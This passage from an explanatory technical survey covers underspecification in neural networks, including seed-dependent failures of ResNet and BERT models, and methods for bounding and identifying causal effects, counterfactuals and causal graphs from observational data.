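Teney and colleagues look for the alternatives by training several networks at once, with a penalty that pushes their gradients with respect to the input to be perpendicular, so that the networks respond to different changes in the input. In the example, the predictors c and s have perpendicular gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the penalty does not single out this pair, because 2c − s and (c + 2s)/3 also have perpendicular gradients and fit the data. The method can reveal that a task is underspecified, but choosing among the networks still requires expert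 knowledge or data from another distribution.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A random seed determines the arbitrary choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kinds of network with different seeds and checked that their held-out performance was nearly equal. They then applied stress tests, which measure performance on inputs chosen to differ from the training data in some relevant way.

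Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Thirty copies of a larger classifier, pre-trained on far more images, averaged 86.2 per cent on the ordinary photographs, with a similarly small standard deviation. On photographs with distorted contrast, it rose to 1.9 points.

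Some variation is expected on small or difficult test sets, so D'Amour and colleagues also checked whether chance could explain it. Ten classifiers of retinal photographs varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data, and sampling noise was unlikely to explain this (p = 0.007). The evidence was weaker for ten classifiers of skin conditions. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but the excess looked systematic in only one of the four types tested (p = 0.03), and the analysis was exploratory.

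They also trained 100 networks based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to rate the similarity of two sentences. The networks' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The stress test measured whether a network rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the networks. Networks that relied more on gender were not clearly more accurate.

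McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pre-trained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small final classifier. Their accuracy on the standard test ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. But on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The low-scoring copies apparently treated a sentence as implying any other sentence made of the same words, a shortcut that often works in the training data.

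D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such failures from those in which the best predictor on the training distribution has to use a spurious feature. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and the marks may carry information that the rest of the image lacks. A network trained on such images gains accuracy by using the marks, so we would expect networks trained from every seed to have the same defect. In an underspecified task, a network without the defect would be just as accurate, and the seed can determine which kind of network training produces.

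Varying the seed can reveal underspecification but can't rule it out, because seeds can agree even when a task is underspecified. In the example with c and s, every run of gradient descent that starts from zero gives t = 1/2.

### Language models with equal test loss

BERT is far weaker than current language models, but even a perfect score on the training distribution wouldn't remove the problem. *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) considers models that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next symbol. The test loss measures how well a model predicts text from the training distribution, so the model's response to a prompt that never occurs in that distribution has no effect on the loss.

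In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers on strings such as aabb and aaabbb, which have equal numbers of a's and b's (rule 1) and no a after a b (rule 2). The prompt abaa breaks rule 2, so it never occurs in the training data, but a model can still satisfy rule 1 by adding bb. Across 20 random seeds, the transformers satisfied rule 1 on 43.7 per cent of such prompts. Two other versions, trained further on either helpful or misleading examples, reached the same test loss but had very different success rates. Since all three versions had the same test loss, the 43.7 per cent must come from the architecture and the training process.

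Few real prompts are impossible, but many are so improbable that a similar result holds. Suppose a prompt has a probability of one in a billion and its two possible answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A model that swaps the two answers' probabilities ranks the wrong answer first, but its average loss per sequence rises by less than 10⁻¹⁰. Reizinger and colleagues use this idea to study in-context learning, the ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt. In a simplified setting where a model provably has this ability, they construct a second model that lacks it but has almost exactly the same loss.

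Weights can matter even when two models compute exactly the same function, because further training can separate them. For example, the network y = abx computes the same function whether (a, b) is (2, 3) or (1, 6). If new data require a slightly larger slope, a small step of gradient descent changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 13 for the first setting and 37 for the second. The second network therefore adapts almost three times as fast.

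### A limit that more observations cannot lower

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a lower bound on how wrong a learner can be about interventions. Let R(P, Q) be the share of permitted interventions to which models P and Q give different answers. Suppose that both models fit the observational data. The data would then be the same whichever of the two is true, so a learner with no other information returns the same model L in either case. Wherever P and Q disagree, L must disagree with at least one of them. Therefore

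R(L, P) + R(L, Q) ≥ R(P, Q),

and at least one of the two errors on the left is no smaller than R(P, Q)/2. The argument also covers learners that make random choices, if we average their errors. More observations can lower the bound only by ruling out P or Q, which is impossible if the two models differ only in situations that never occur in the data.

This bounds the worst case. A learner with a built-in preference for P makes no error if P is true, but observational data can't show that the preference was right. In the example with c and s, if the truth could be either y = c or y = s, the predictor t = 1/2 has the smallest worst-case error, and it is wrong by half a unit in both cases.

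Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this limit on images of three handwritten digits, each coloured with a hue between green and red. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left of the other two digits if it is small (less than 5) and the right one otherwise. The correct label indicates whether the selected digit is large. In the basic training set, large digits are always close to red and small digits close to green, so a rule that uses hue instead of shape also labels every image correctly.

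They trained ordinary image classifiers on these images and then edited one digit at a time, either changing its hue or replacing it with a digit of the other size. The table gives the percentage of edits for which the classifiers disagreed with the shape-based labels, averaged over three seeds.

| Digits with random hue in training | 300 images | 3,000 images | 10,000 images | 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
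| None | 26.4% | 26.3% | 26.4% | 26.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 26.3% | 25.5% | 23.7% | 13.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 25.5% | 16.1% | 8.7% | 3.2% |

In the top row, the error on held-out images was zero from 300 training images onwards, but the error on edits never fell. The shape rule and the hue rule disagree on 26.6 per cent of the edits, so these classifiers had learned almost exactly the hue rule. By the inequality above, no learner could guarantee an average error below 13.3 per cent under both rules. In the other two rows, some digits have a hue that doesn't match their size, and more training images help because they contain more of these exceptions.

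### Certifying agreement through interventions

Interventions can remove the ambiguity, but trying all of them may be too expensive. Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a procedure called Interventional Separation Selection (ISS) that needs only some of them. It starts with every candidate model that fits the observations and assigns a cost to each intervention. It then repeats three steps:

1. Find the cheapest intervention on which two remaining candidates disagree.
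2. Perform that intervention on the real system.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted a different result.

The procedure stops when the remaining candidates make the same predictions for all interventions up to a chosen cost, called the radius. If the true model was among the original candidates, it remains because its predictions were always correct. Every remaining candidate then matches the true model on all interventions within the radius, including those that nobody performed. The candidates may still differ beyond the radius, so ISS can certify behaviour within it without identifying a unique model.

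In the experiments, the "real system" is a trained network. The certificates therefore describe how the network responds to edited images, not whether shape or hue determines the label in the world. Each network has a separate component for each digit, each ending in a single unit that should represent the digit's size. The question is how this unit depends on shape and hue.

The simplest version uses only pure red and pure green. Observed images show how each unit responds to small green digits and large red ones, but not to small red or large green ones. That leaves two unknown responses for each of the three digits, so there are 2⁶ = 64 candidates. An answer with two possible values can at best halve the number of candidates, so some cases require at least six interventions. ISS never needed more than six to certify all image edits that change up to two properties.

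With continuous hues there are infinitely many candidates, so Khanzadeh and colleagues use integer programming to check exactly whether any two still differ in output probability by more than a tolerance of 0.05. They audited 15 networks on ten images each. At a radius of 0.5, which allows hues to change but not a digit to be replaced, ISS needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, out of about 212 possible. The total cost was 4.0, compared with 33.9 for choosing interventions at random and stopping by the same criterion. Doubling the radius raised the average to 37.6 interventions.

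Held-out accuracy would have been misleading about these networks. Those trained on digits whose hue always matched their size scored 100 per cent on images of that kind, and those that saw a random hue for half of their digits scored 98.7 per cent. But the first group responded to hue, and the intended shape-based description was wrong for 32 per cent of the interventions on them within a radius of 1.

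### When the truth is not among the candidates

The guarantee depends on the true model being among the original candidates. The true model was among them for 96 per cent of the images, and all 1,728 runs on those images gave correct certificates. For the remaining images, the observations had led to slightly wrong limits on how a unit could respond, and 12 per cent of the certificates were false.

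Every candidate model assumes that the pointer's unit controls which of the other digits the network selects. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three additional networks that violate this assumption, and the candidates failed more seriously on them. In these networks, a second component makes the selection and the pointer's unit has no effect on the output. The unit and the second component both respond to the pointer's hue, so the candidates fit all the observed images perfectly.

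When ISS could only edit the images, its certificates for these networks were correct, because some candidates correctly predict the response to every edit. But when it could also set the pointer's unit directly, 97 per cent of the runs at a radius of 1 ended with a false certificate. ISS tests only interventions for which the candidates predict different results. Every candidate wrongly predicts that changing the pointer's unit can change the selection, so nothing in the procedure prompts a test of that prediction.

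Twenty randomly chosen interventions contradicted 69 per cent of the false certificates. Choosing all interventions at random from the start revealed in 97 per cent of runs that no candidate was correct, but this approach was less efficient in most of the other experiments.

But passing such checks doesn't prove that a certificate is true. If the remaining candidates are wrong on 5 per cent of the interventions, 20 independent random checks will miss every error with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Reducing that probability to 5 per cent would take about 60 checks, and rarer errors would require proportionally more.

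## Can a flexible network learn the effects of interventions from observational data?

In general, a flexible network can't learn the effects of interventions from observational data, even if the data are unlimited and the network can represent every possible mechanism. An example with just two binary variables shows why.

Suppose X and Y each take the values 0 and 1 equally often, and they match in 80 per cent of cases. Then both are 1 in 40 per cent of cases, both are 0 in 40 per cent, and each of the two mixed combinations occurs in 10 per cent. We want to know P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), the probability that Y is 1 if we set X to 1.

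If X causes Y and no hidden variable affects both, setting X to 1 gives the same result as observing X = 1, so the probability that Y = 1 is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If Y causes X, or if a hidden variable causes both and X has no effect on Y, setting X doesn't change Y and the probability is 0.5. All three models fit the data exactly.

### Bounds without assumptions about confounding

X could also affect Y while a hidden variable affects both, which allows answers other than 0.5 and 0.8. To find the full range, we can divide the population by the value that X has without any intervention. Half the population already has X = 1, so setting X to 1 changes nothing for them, and they contribute 0.4 to the probability that Y = 1. The data contain no information about how the other half would respond. If none of them would have Y = 1, the answer is 0.4, and if all of them would, it is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. In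 general,

P(X = 1, Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) ≤ P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0).

Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, credit these bounds to Manski (1990) and to Tian and Pearl (2000). The bounds are as tight as possible, because each end is reached by some SCM.

The same reasoning puts P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) between 0.1 and 0.6. The average effect of X is the difference between the two probabilities, so it lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For two binary variables, this range always has width 1 and contains zero, so without further assumptions, observational data never show whether X raises or lowers Y.

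### Seeing, doing and imagining

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) sorts questions about a system into three levels. Seeing covers passive observation, such as how common Y = 1 is among cases with X = 1. Doing covers interventions. Imagining covers counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened in a case where we already know what did happen. For example, if a patient took an aspirin and the headache went away, would it have gone away without the aspirin?

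Experiments don't generally answer counterfactual questions. Suppose that X causes Y without confounding, and that an experiment has confirmed that Y = 1 in 80 per cent of cases under do(X = 1) and 20 per cent under do(X = 0). Two different populations would give these results:

- In 80 per cent of cases Y copies X, and in 20 per cent it takes the opposite value.
- In 60 per cent of cases Y copies X, in 20 per cent it is always 1, and in 20 per cent it is always 0.

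The two populations differ in how likely it is that a case with X = 1 and Y = 1 would have had Y = 0 if X had been 0. In the first population this is certain, because only the copying cases have X = 1 and Y = 1. In the second the probability is 0.6/0.8, or 75 per cent. No experiment of this kind can distinguish the two populations, since we can't observe the same case under both values of X.

The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues generalises these examples. For a given SCM, a higher level collapses to a lower one if every SCM that matches the given one on all lower-level questions also matches it on all higher-level ones. By the theorem, the probability of a collapse is zero for an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution.

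In exceptional cases, an experiment can also answer all counterfactual questions. If X is a fair coin flip and Y always copies X, an experiment shows that Y = 1 whenever we set X to 1 and Y = 0 whenever we set it to 0. Y must then copy X in every case, so we know what Y would have been if X had been different.

The theorem means that some causal questions, but not necessarily all, can't be answered from observational data alone. Answering them requires assumptions or other data.

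### Neural causal models

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) show in *The Causal-Neural Connection* why even a highly flexible network can't get around this limit by trying to learn the whole SCM. They define a neural causal model as an SCM in which a separate neural network computes each variable from its direct causes and from noise terms drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Networks for different variables can share a noise term, which then acts as a hidden confounder.

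Their first theorem states that if an SCM has no causal cycles and its observed variables have finitely many values, some neural causal model matches it exactly on all three levels.

The X–Y example shows how this is possible. If X may affect Y and a hidden variable may affect both, a case can have X = 0 or X = 1, and Y can respond to X in four ways: it is always 0, always 1, equal to X or the opposite of X. This gives eight types of case, so we can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into eight pieces, each as long as its type's share of cases. A single shared noise term is drawn uniformly from the interval, and the piece it falls in determines the type. The networks only need to detect which piece that is.

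For almost every structural causal model, some neural causal model has the same observational distribution but gives different answers about interventions. This is a corollary of the causal hierarchy theorem.

Xia and colleagues illustrate this with an invented system in which diet and blood pressure share a hidden cause. They construct four neural causal models that reproduce the observational distribution exactly but predict different rates of high blood pressure if everyone ate a diet high in vegetables.

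| Neural causal model | High blood pressure if everyone eats the diet |
|---|---|
| Diet affects blood pressure, no confounding | 37.5% |
| Blood pressure affects diet | 51.6% |
| Confounding, chosen to maximise the answer | 64.8% |
| Confounding, chosen to minimise the answer | 21.1% |

The true figure in the invented system is 46.9 per cent. Depending on the model, a researcher would conclude that the diet lowers blood pressure, raises it or has no effect.

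A sufficiently expressive family of networks contains a correct one, but learning the effects of interventions also requires data that rule out the networks that give wrong answers. Training on observational data rewards only matching the observational distribution, which all four models do perfectly. A larger network can represent more mechanisms, so increasing its size can add models to this equivalence class but cannot remove any.

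### Imposing a causal graph

Xia and colleagues address this problem by building a known causal graph into the networks. Each network receives only the direct causes of its variable as inputs, and networks share noise terms only where the graph allows a hidden common cause. The restricted family can still reproduce all the interventional distributions of any SCM with that graph.

In the diet example, suppose a doctor tells us that diet may affect blood pressure, that blood pressure cannot affect diet, and that the two may have a hidden common cause. This rules out the second model in the table, but the other three remain, and the answer can still be anything from 21.1 to 64.8 per cent.

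A richer graph can remove the ambiguity without anyone measuring the hidden cause. Suppose we also record whether each person's sodium intake is high. We assume that diet affects blood pressure only through sodium, and that sodium has no hidden common cause with either of the others. We can then calculate the answer in three steps:

1. In the data, 25 per cent of people on the diet have high sodium intake. There is no confounding between diet and sodium, so the same would be true if we assigned everyone the diet.
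2. To find the effect of sodium, we compare people who have the same diet, because the hidden cause is related to sodium only through diet. Averaging over the two diet groups in proportion to their size gives a 75 per cent rate of high blood pressure if everyone's sodium intake is high, and 37.5 per cent if it is low.
3. Combining these gives 0.25 × 75 + 0.75 × 37.5, or about 46.9 per cent, which is the true answer.

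The weights and mechanisms are not identifiable, so a neural causal model can have this graph and match the data even if its networks work quite differently from the real mechanisms. The answer is still identifiable because every such model gives the same one.

Xia and colleagues prove that this correspondence is general. An effect is identifiable within the family of neural causal models with a given graph if and only if it is identifiable from the graph and the observational distribution by traditional methods. One direction is immediate because neural causal models are SCMs, so if all SCMs with that graph and distribution agree on the effect, the neural ones do too. For the other direction, suppose two SCMs match the graph and the data but disagree about the effect. For each SCM, there is a neural causal model with the same graph that matches it on every intervention, so the two neural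 models also disagree.

All of this depends on the graph being correct, which a perfect fit to the data can't confirm. If we assume there are no hidden confounders, every effect is identifiable, and the method always returns a definite answer, even if the assumption is false. Under some further assumptions about the mechanisms, we can infer the graph itself from observational data, as the next section explains.

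### Maximising and minimising the effect

It may be hard to see whether an effect is identifiable in a complicated graph. Traditional methods decide this with the symbolic rules of the do-calculus. Xia and colleagues instead search by training two neural causal models with the same graph, both of which must match the observational distribution. One is trained to maximize the effect and the other to minimize it. If the two effects are equal, every other model in the family must give the same effect, so it is identifiable. If they differ, the effect isn't identifiable, and the two values bound it.

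In the X–Y example, a graph with X → Y and a hidden common cause would give 0.9 and 0.4. Without the hidden common cause, both models would give 0.8.

Xia and colleagues tested the method on eight small graphs, four with an identifiable effect and four without. For each graph they simulated 20 systems of binary variables and drew 10,000 observations from each. They trained the pair of models four times per system and declared the effect identifiable if the average gap, plus a margin for random variation, was below a threshold of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05.

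The gap slowly shrank towards zero during training when the effect was identifiable, but quickly grew and stayed large when it wasn't. Accuracy on the non-identifiable graphs was high throughout training, and perfect on two of them. On the identifiable graphs, it rose gradually.

They also trained an ordinary generative model without a causal graph and treated P(Y | X) as the effect of X. As the sample grew to a million observations, this model fitted the data better, but its estimate of the effect stayed wrong for three of the four identifiable graphs. It was right for the fourth only because P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) are equal there. The neural causal models' estimates were about as accurate as those of a specialised statistical method.

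### What optimisation errors do to the test

The guarantee assumes perfect optimisation. In practice, each model minimises a sum of two terms, one for how badly it fits the data and one for the effect, with a weight λ on the second. As long as λ is above zero, a model can lower this sum by fitting the data slightly worse if doing so reduces the effect term enough.

When X causes Y without confounding in the X–Y example, the effect is q = P(Y = 1 | X = 1), which should be 0.8. With the loss that Xia and colleagues use, we calculate that the maximising model ends at q = (0.4 + λ)/(0.5 + λ) and the minimising model at q = 0.4/(0.5 + λ).

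| λ | Maximum | Minimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.933 | 0.267 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 0.001 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.002 |

Xia and colleagues lower λ from 1 to 0.001 during training, which helps explain why the gap shrinks slowly on identifiable graphs. If training stops too early, an identifiable effect looks non-identifiable.

The opposite error is more dangerous. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) warns that local optimisation can miss the extreme models and return a range that is too narrow. A small λ makes this more likely because training then pushes the models only weakly towards the extremes. If both models stop near the same value, a non-identifiable effect looks identifiable. Networks too small to represent the extreme models could cause the same mistake, so the test needs flexible networks even though flexibility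 alone can't identify an effect.

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't fully understand how errors in fitting the data affect conclusions about interventions. In the later *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) add that optimisation is difficult with many variables, and that the full graph is hard to specify in some of these settings.

### Newer methods for computing bounds

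For discrete variables, exact methods can compute bounds by optimising over the shares of every type of case. Two binary variables need only eight types, but two variables with ten values each need a hundred billion (10 × 10¹⁰), because there are 10¹⁰ functions from the values of X to the values of Y. This growth is one reason to use neural networks instead.

Zhu, Amruth and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*, avoid the unreliable region near λ = 0. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the effect changes almost linearly with λ when λ is small, so they train models at several moderate values of λ, fit a straight line and read off its value at zero. This method also works in the X–Y example, where the maximising model gives 0.8077 at λ = 0.02 and 0.8039 at λ = 0.01, and a line through these points reaches 0.8002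 at zero.

In one test, the true average effect could be anywhere between −0.427 and 0.361. The trained models gave a range of about −0.450 to 0.388 without extrapolation and −0.430 to 0.363 with it.

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with two earlier neural methods, BCCE and NeuralPartialID, and with Autobounds, which uses conventional optimisation. Most of the test problems included an instrument, a variable that affects the treatment and influences the outcome only through the treatment. For each problem, the table gives the average distance between the estimated and true bounds over ten datasets, with the upper and lower bounds combined.

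| Problem | Autobounds | BCCE | NeuralPartialID | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument, two-valued variables | 0 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Instrument, three-valued variables | 0 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Instrument and a proxy variable | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Instrument and a mediator | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Autobounds didn't finish converging on the last two problems, but its bounds are only too wide, so they still contain every possible value of the effect. The neural methods don't guarantee this, so an error of 0.02 could mean that the true effect lies just outside the reported range.

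BCCE and NeuralPartialID became less accurate with wider networks, even though wider networks can represent more models. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to unstable training. Their own method currently works only for discrete variables, and its guarantee assumes that training finds the best model at each λ.

Bellot and Dhir train one transformer to handle many problems, instead of training new networks for each. They generate many random SCMs, simulate a dataset from each and compute the true answer to a causal question. The transformer learns to predict a probability distribution over the answer from the dataset. The random SCMs cover every possible model of the observed discrete variables, so with enough data and a sufficiently well-trained transformer, the lowest and highest answers to which it assigns positive probability are the true bounds on the answer.

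They tested this on two binary variables. With 400 observations, the transformer's predicted ranges had an average width of 0.63, the same as those from an older sampling method, but took 25 milliseconds to compute instead of about 1.5 seconds. Both methods' ranges contained the correct values in essentially every run.

Once the dataset is large, only the ends of the predicted distribution are informative about the true effect. Its shape between them depends on how often the researchers generated each kind of SCM, and more observations would not remove this dependence. In the X–Y example, a peak at 0.8 would mean only that many of the generated models had no confounding.

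### What would have happened in a particular case

*Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (2022) shows that the max–min search also works for counterfactual questions. Many researchers instead fit a generative network for each variable and use the fitted networks to compute counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) show that this can fail even if the causal graph is known and there is no hidden confounding.

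In their example, a treatment T is 0 or 1 and a noise term U is uniform between 0 and 1. Two mechanisms for the outcome Y fit the same data:

- Y = U if T = 1, and Y = U − 1 if T = 0.
- Y = U if T = 1, and Y = −U if T = 0.

In both mechanisms, Y is uniform between 0 and 1 with treatment and between −1 and 0 without it. They therefore also agree about every intervention on T. But they disagree about how an untreated person with Y = −0.3 would have fared with treatment. Under the first mechanism U must be 0.7, so Y would have been 0.7, while under the second U is 0.3 and Y would have been 0.3.

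Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that, given some smoothness, counterfactuals are identifiable if the outcome and the noise are each a single number, and the outcome always increases with the noise, or always decreases with it, whatever the values of its causes. A person then keeps the same rank under every treatment. In the example, −0.3 is at the 70th percentile of untreated outcomes, so the treated outcome must be 0.7, the 70th percentile of treated outcomes. Models that add noise to a function of the causes meet the condition on increasing outcomes.

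The second mechanism violates the assumption of a constant direction, because Y increases with U under treatment and decreases with U without treatment. But both mechanisms fit the data equally well, so only knowledge of the subject can justify the assumption.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that counterfactuals are not identifiable in general when the noise has two or more dimensions. Suppose the noise U consists of two independent standard normal numbers. Rotating U around the origin leaves its distribution unchanged, so we can rotate it for some treatments and not for others without affecting the fit. For example, let Y = U without treatment and Y = U + (5, 0) with treatment. An untreated person with Y = (2, 0) would have had (7, 0) with treatment. If the treated mechanism first rotates U by 90 degrees, the same person would have had (0, 2) + (5, 0) = (5, 2).

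Identifying counterfactuals in this case requires either other kinds of data or further restrictions on the mechanism. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) gives conditions that allow hidden confounders. A later section discusses counterfactuals from several environments.

When no theorem applies, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman suggest measuring the ambiguity. They train one model to fit the data, then a second to fit equally well while disagreeing with the first as much as possible about counterfactuals. If the real mechanism belongs to the same family of models, the largest possible disagreement is an upper limit on the first model's average error.

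They tried this on a simulated system in which the thickness of an image's strokes affects its brightness. The mechanism meets the conditions of their theorem, and the second model's fit worsened as soon as they rewarded disagreement. In another simulation, with two-dimensional noise, the fit stayed good until the average squared disagreement reached about 1. They had scaled the system so that changing the cause altered the outcome by about 1 on the same measure. In the worst case, the first model's counterfactuals would therefore be no more accurate than predicting no change in the outcome.

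This check also relies on a search, so it has the same weakness as the max–min test. A second model that fits equally well and gives very different counterfactuals proves that the counterfactuals are ambiguous, but failure to find one may only mean that the optimisation stopped too soon.

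## Which assumptions make a causal graph unique in observational data?

The methods in the last section start from a known causal graph. To recover the graph from observational data, researchers rely on two kinds of assumptions. One kind connects the arrows to independences in the data and usually leaves several possible graphs. The other restricts the form of the mechanisms and can leave only one. With either kind, researchers normally also assume that no hidden variable affects two of the observed ones, and we do the same here unless stated otherwise.

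### Chains, forks and colliders

Suppose that arrows link Y to both X and Z, but no arrow links X and Z. There are four possible graphs.

| Graph | Name | X and Z overall | X and Z among cases with the same Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Chain | Dependent | Independent |
| X ← Y ← Z | Chain | Dependent | Independent |
| X ← Y → Z | Fork | Dependent | Independent |
| X → Y ← Z | Collider | Independent | Dependent |

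The last column concerns conditional independence. In a chain from rainfall to river level to flooding, knowing the rainfall doesn't help us predict flooding once we know the river's level. With a collider, which is a common effect of two variables, knowing the effect can make unrelated causes dependent. Rain and a lawn sprinkler may be unrelated, but if the lawn is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on.

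Independence tests can therefore distinguish the collider from the other three graphs, but not those three from each other. Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. A theorem by Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl, cited in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013), states that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked. Two variables can't form a collider, so X → Y and Y → X are always equivalent.

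Inferring a graph from independences also requires faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Faithfulness fails when two causal paths cancel, as in an example adapted from Peters and colleagues. Let Y := X + N₁ and Z := Y − X + N₂, where X and both noise terms are independent and standard normal. X raises Z through Y and lowers it directly by the same amount, so X and Z are independent. The collider X → Y ← Z gives the same joint distribution if Z has variance 2 and Y := X + 0.5Z plus noise of variance 0.5. A method that assumes faithfulness will return the collider, which wrongly implies that changing Y has no effect on Z.

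### Two variables fit both directions

If two variables X and Y are dependent and the mechanism is unrestricted, observational data contain no information about the causal direction between them. Let F(y | x) be the probability that Y is at most y when X = x, and define N = F(Y | X). For continuous variables, N is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of X, so it is independent of X. Inverting F in y gives Y as a function of X and N. Swapping X and Y in this construction gives X as a function of Y and noise N′ that is independent of Y.

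For example, suppose (X, Y) is uniformly distributed on the triangle 0 < X < Y < 1. Given X, Y is uniform between X and 1, so Y = X + (1 − X)N, where N is uniform on (0, 1) and independent of X. Given Y, X is uniform between 0 and Y, so X = Y·N′, where N′ is uniform on (0, 1) and independent of Y. Both equations reproduce the joint distribution exactly, and a sufficiently flexible network can represent either.

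Peters and colleagues prove the general version, that if a distribution has all the independences a graph implies, some SCM with that graph generates the distribution. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so it fits any distribution over those variables.

### The additive-noise argument

Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, assume that the effect Y is a function of the cause X plus independent noise: Y = f(X) + N, with N independent of X. The cause can then shift the distribution of the effect but not change its spread or shape. They show that if a model of this form holds from X to Y, usually none holds from Y to X.

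Let L(x, y) be the logarithm of the joint density, and assume that all densities are smooth and positive everywhere. The proof compares two second derivatives of L.

1. Suppose that a backward model X = g(Y) + N′ fits. Then L(x, y) = a(x − g(y)) + b(y), where a and b are the log-densities of N′ and Y. Differentiating twice with respect to x gives a″, and differentiating once with respect to each variable gives −a″·g′(y). Their ratio is −1/g′(y), which doesn't depend on x.
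2. The forward model gives L(x, y) = ν(y − f(x)) + ξ(x), where ν and ξ are the log-densities of N and X. Here the same ratio is −f′ + (ν′f″ − ξ″)/(ν″f′).
3. If both models fit, the second expression must also be the same for every x once y is fixed.

Suppose X and N are both standard normal. The ratio becomes −f′ − (1 − n·f″)/f′, where n = y − f(x). For f(x) = x + x³ and y = 0, it changes from −2 at x = 0 to −7.25 at x = 1, so no backward model exists. For f(x) = x, it is −2 everywhere, so the test doesn't rule out a backward model. The slope of such a model would be 0.5, because −1/g′ = −2.

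Such a model exists. If Y = X + N, then X = 0.5Y + N′ with N′ = 0.5(X − N). The covariance of N′ and Y is 0.5(1 − 1) = 0, and because they are jointly normal, they are independent. This is why the linear models with normal noise in the first section had no identifiable direction.

Other exceptions exist, but they are rare. Requiring the ratio not to depend on x gives a third-order differential equation for ξ. For a given f and noise distribution, the value, slope and curvature of ξ at one point determine the whole solution, apart from some degenerate cases. The distributions of X that allow a backward model therefore lie in a three-dimensional space, whereas the space of all possible distributions is infinite-dimensional.

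Peters and colleagues extend the result to any number of variables. Their theorem requires each link to be irreversible for at least some values of the other relevant variables, because checking each mechanism separately is not enough. For example, let X₁ be uniform, let X₂ and X₃ both depend on X₁ with normal noise, and let X₃ also depend linearly on X₂. Among cases with the same X₁, the link between X₂ and X₃ is linear and normal, so it can be reversed. The theorem doesn't assume faithfulness, only the milder condition that no mechanism is constant in any of its direct causes. The whole graph is identifiable, for instance, if every mechanism is smooth, nonlinear in each direct cause and has additive normal noise.

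### Other restrictions on the mechanism

Several related model families also make the direction identifiable, apart from exceptions.

| Family | Mechanism | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Linear non-Gaussian | Y = aX + N, N not normal | Curved effects and normal noise |
| Additive noise | Y = f(X) + N | A cause that changes the spread or shape of the noise |
| Post-nonlinear | Y = h(f(X) + N), h invertible | Any interaction of cause and noise other than a final distortion of their sum |
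| Location-scale | Y = f(X) + g(X)·N, g positive | A cause that changes the shape of the noise, such as its skewness |

In the linear non-Gaussian case, let Y = X + N, with X and N uniform between −1 and 1. N′ = 0.5(X − N) is still uncorrelated with Y, but no longer independent of it. If Y = 2, both X and N must be 1, so N′ is 0, but if Y = 0, N′ can be anything between −1 and 1. Peters and colleagues report that a linear model is reversible within the linear family only if X and N are both normal.

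Allowing a wider family of models can remove this uniqueness, so that the causal direction is no longer identifiable. Hoyer and colleagues give the example Y = −X + N, where X and N follow the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed. No linear model fits from Y to X, but the nonlinear model X = g(Y) + noise does, with g(y) = log(1 + e⁻ʸ).

In the post-nonlinear family, h can represent distortion by a measuring instrument. *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model* (Zhang, 2012) lists every case in which the direction of a two-variable model of this kind is not identifiable. *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2022) shows that location-scale models are reversible only in "pathological cases", though no complete list of these cases existed at the time. *Learning a directed acyclic graph with additive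 heteroscedastic errors* (2026) extends identifiability to whole graphs, under conditions on each link like those for additive noise.

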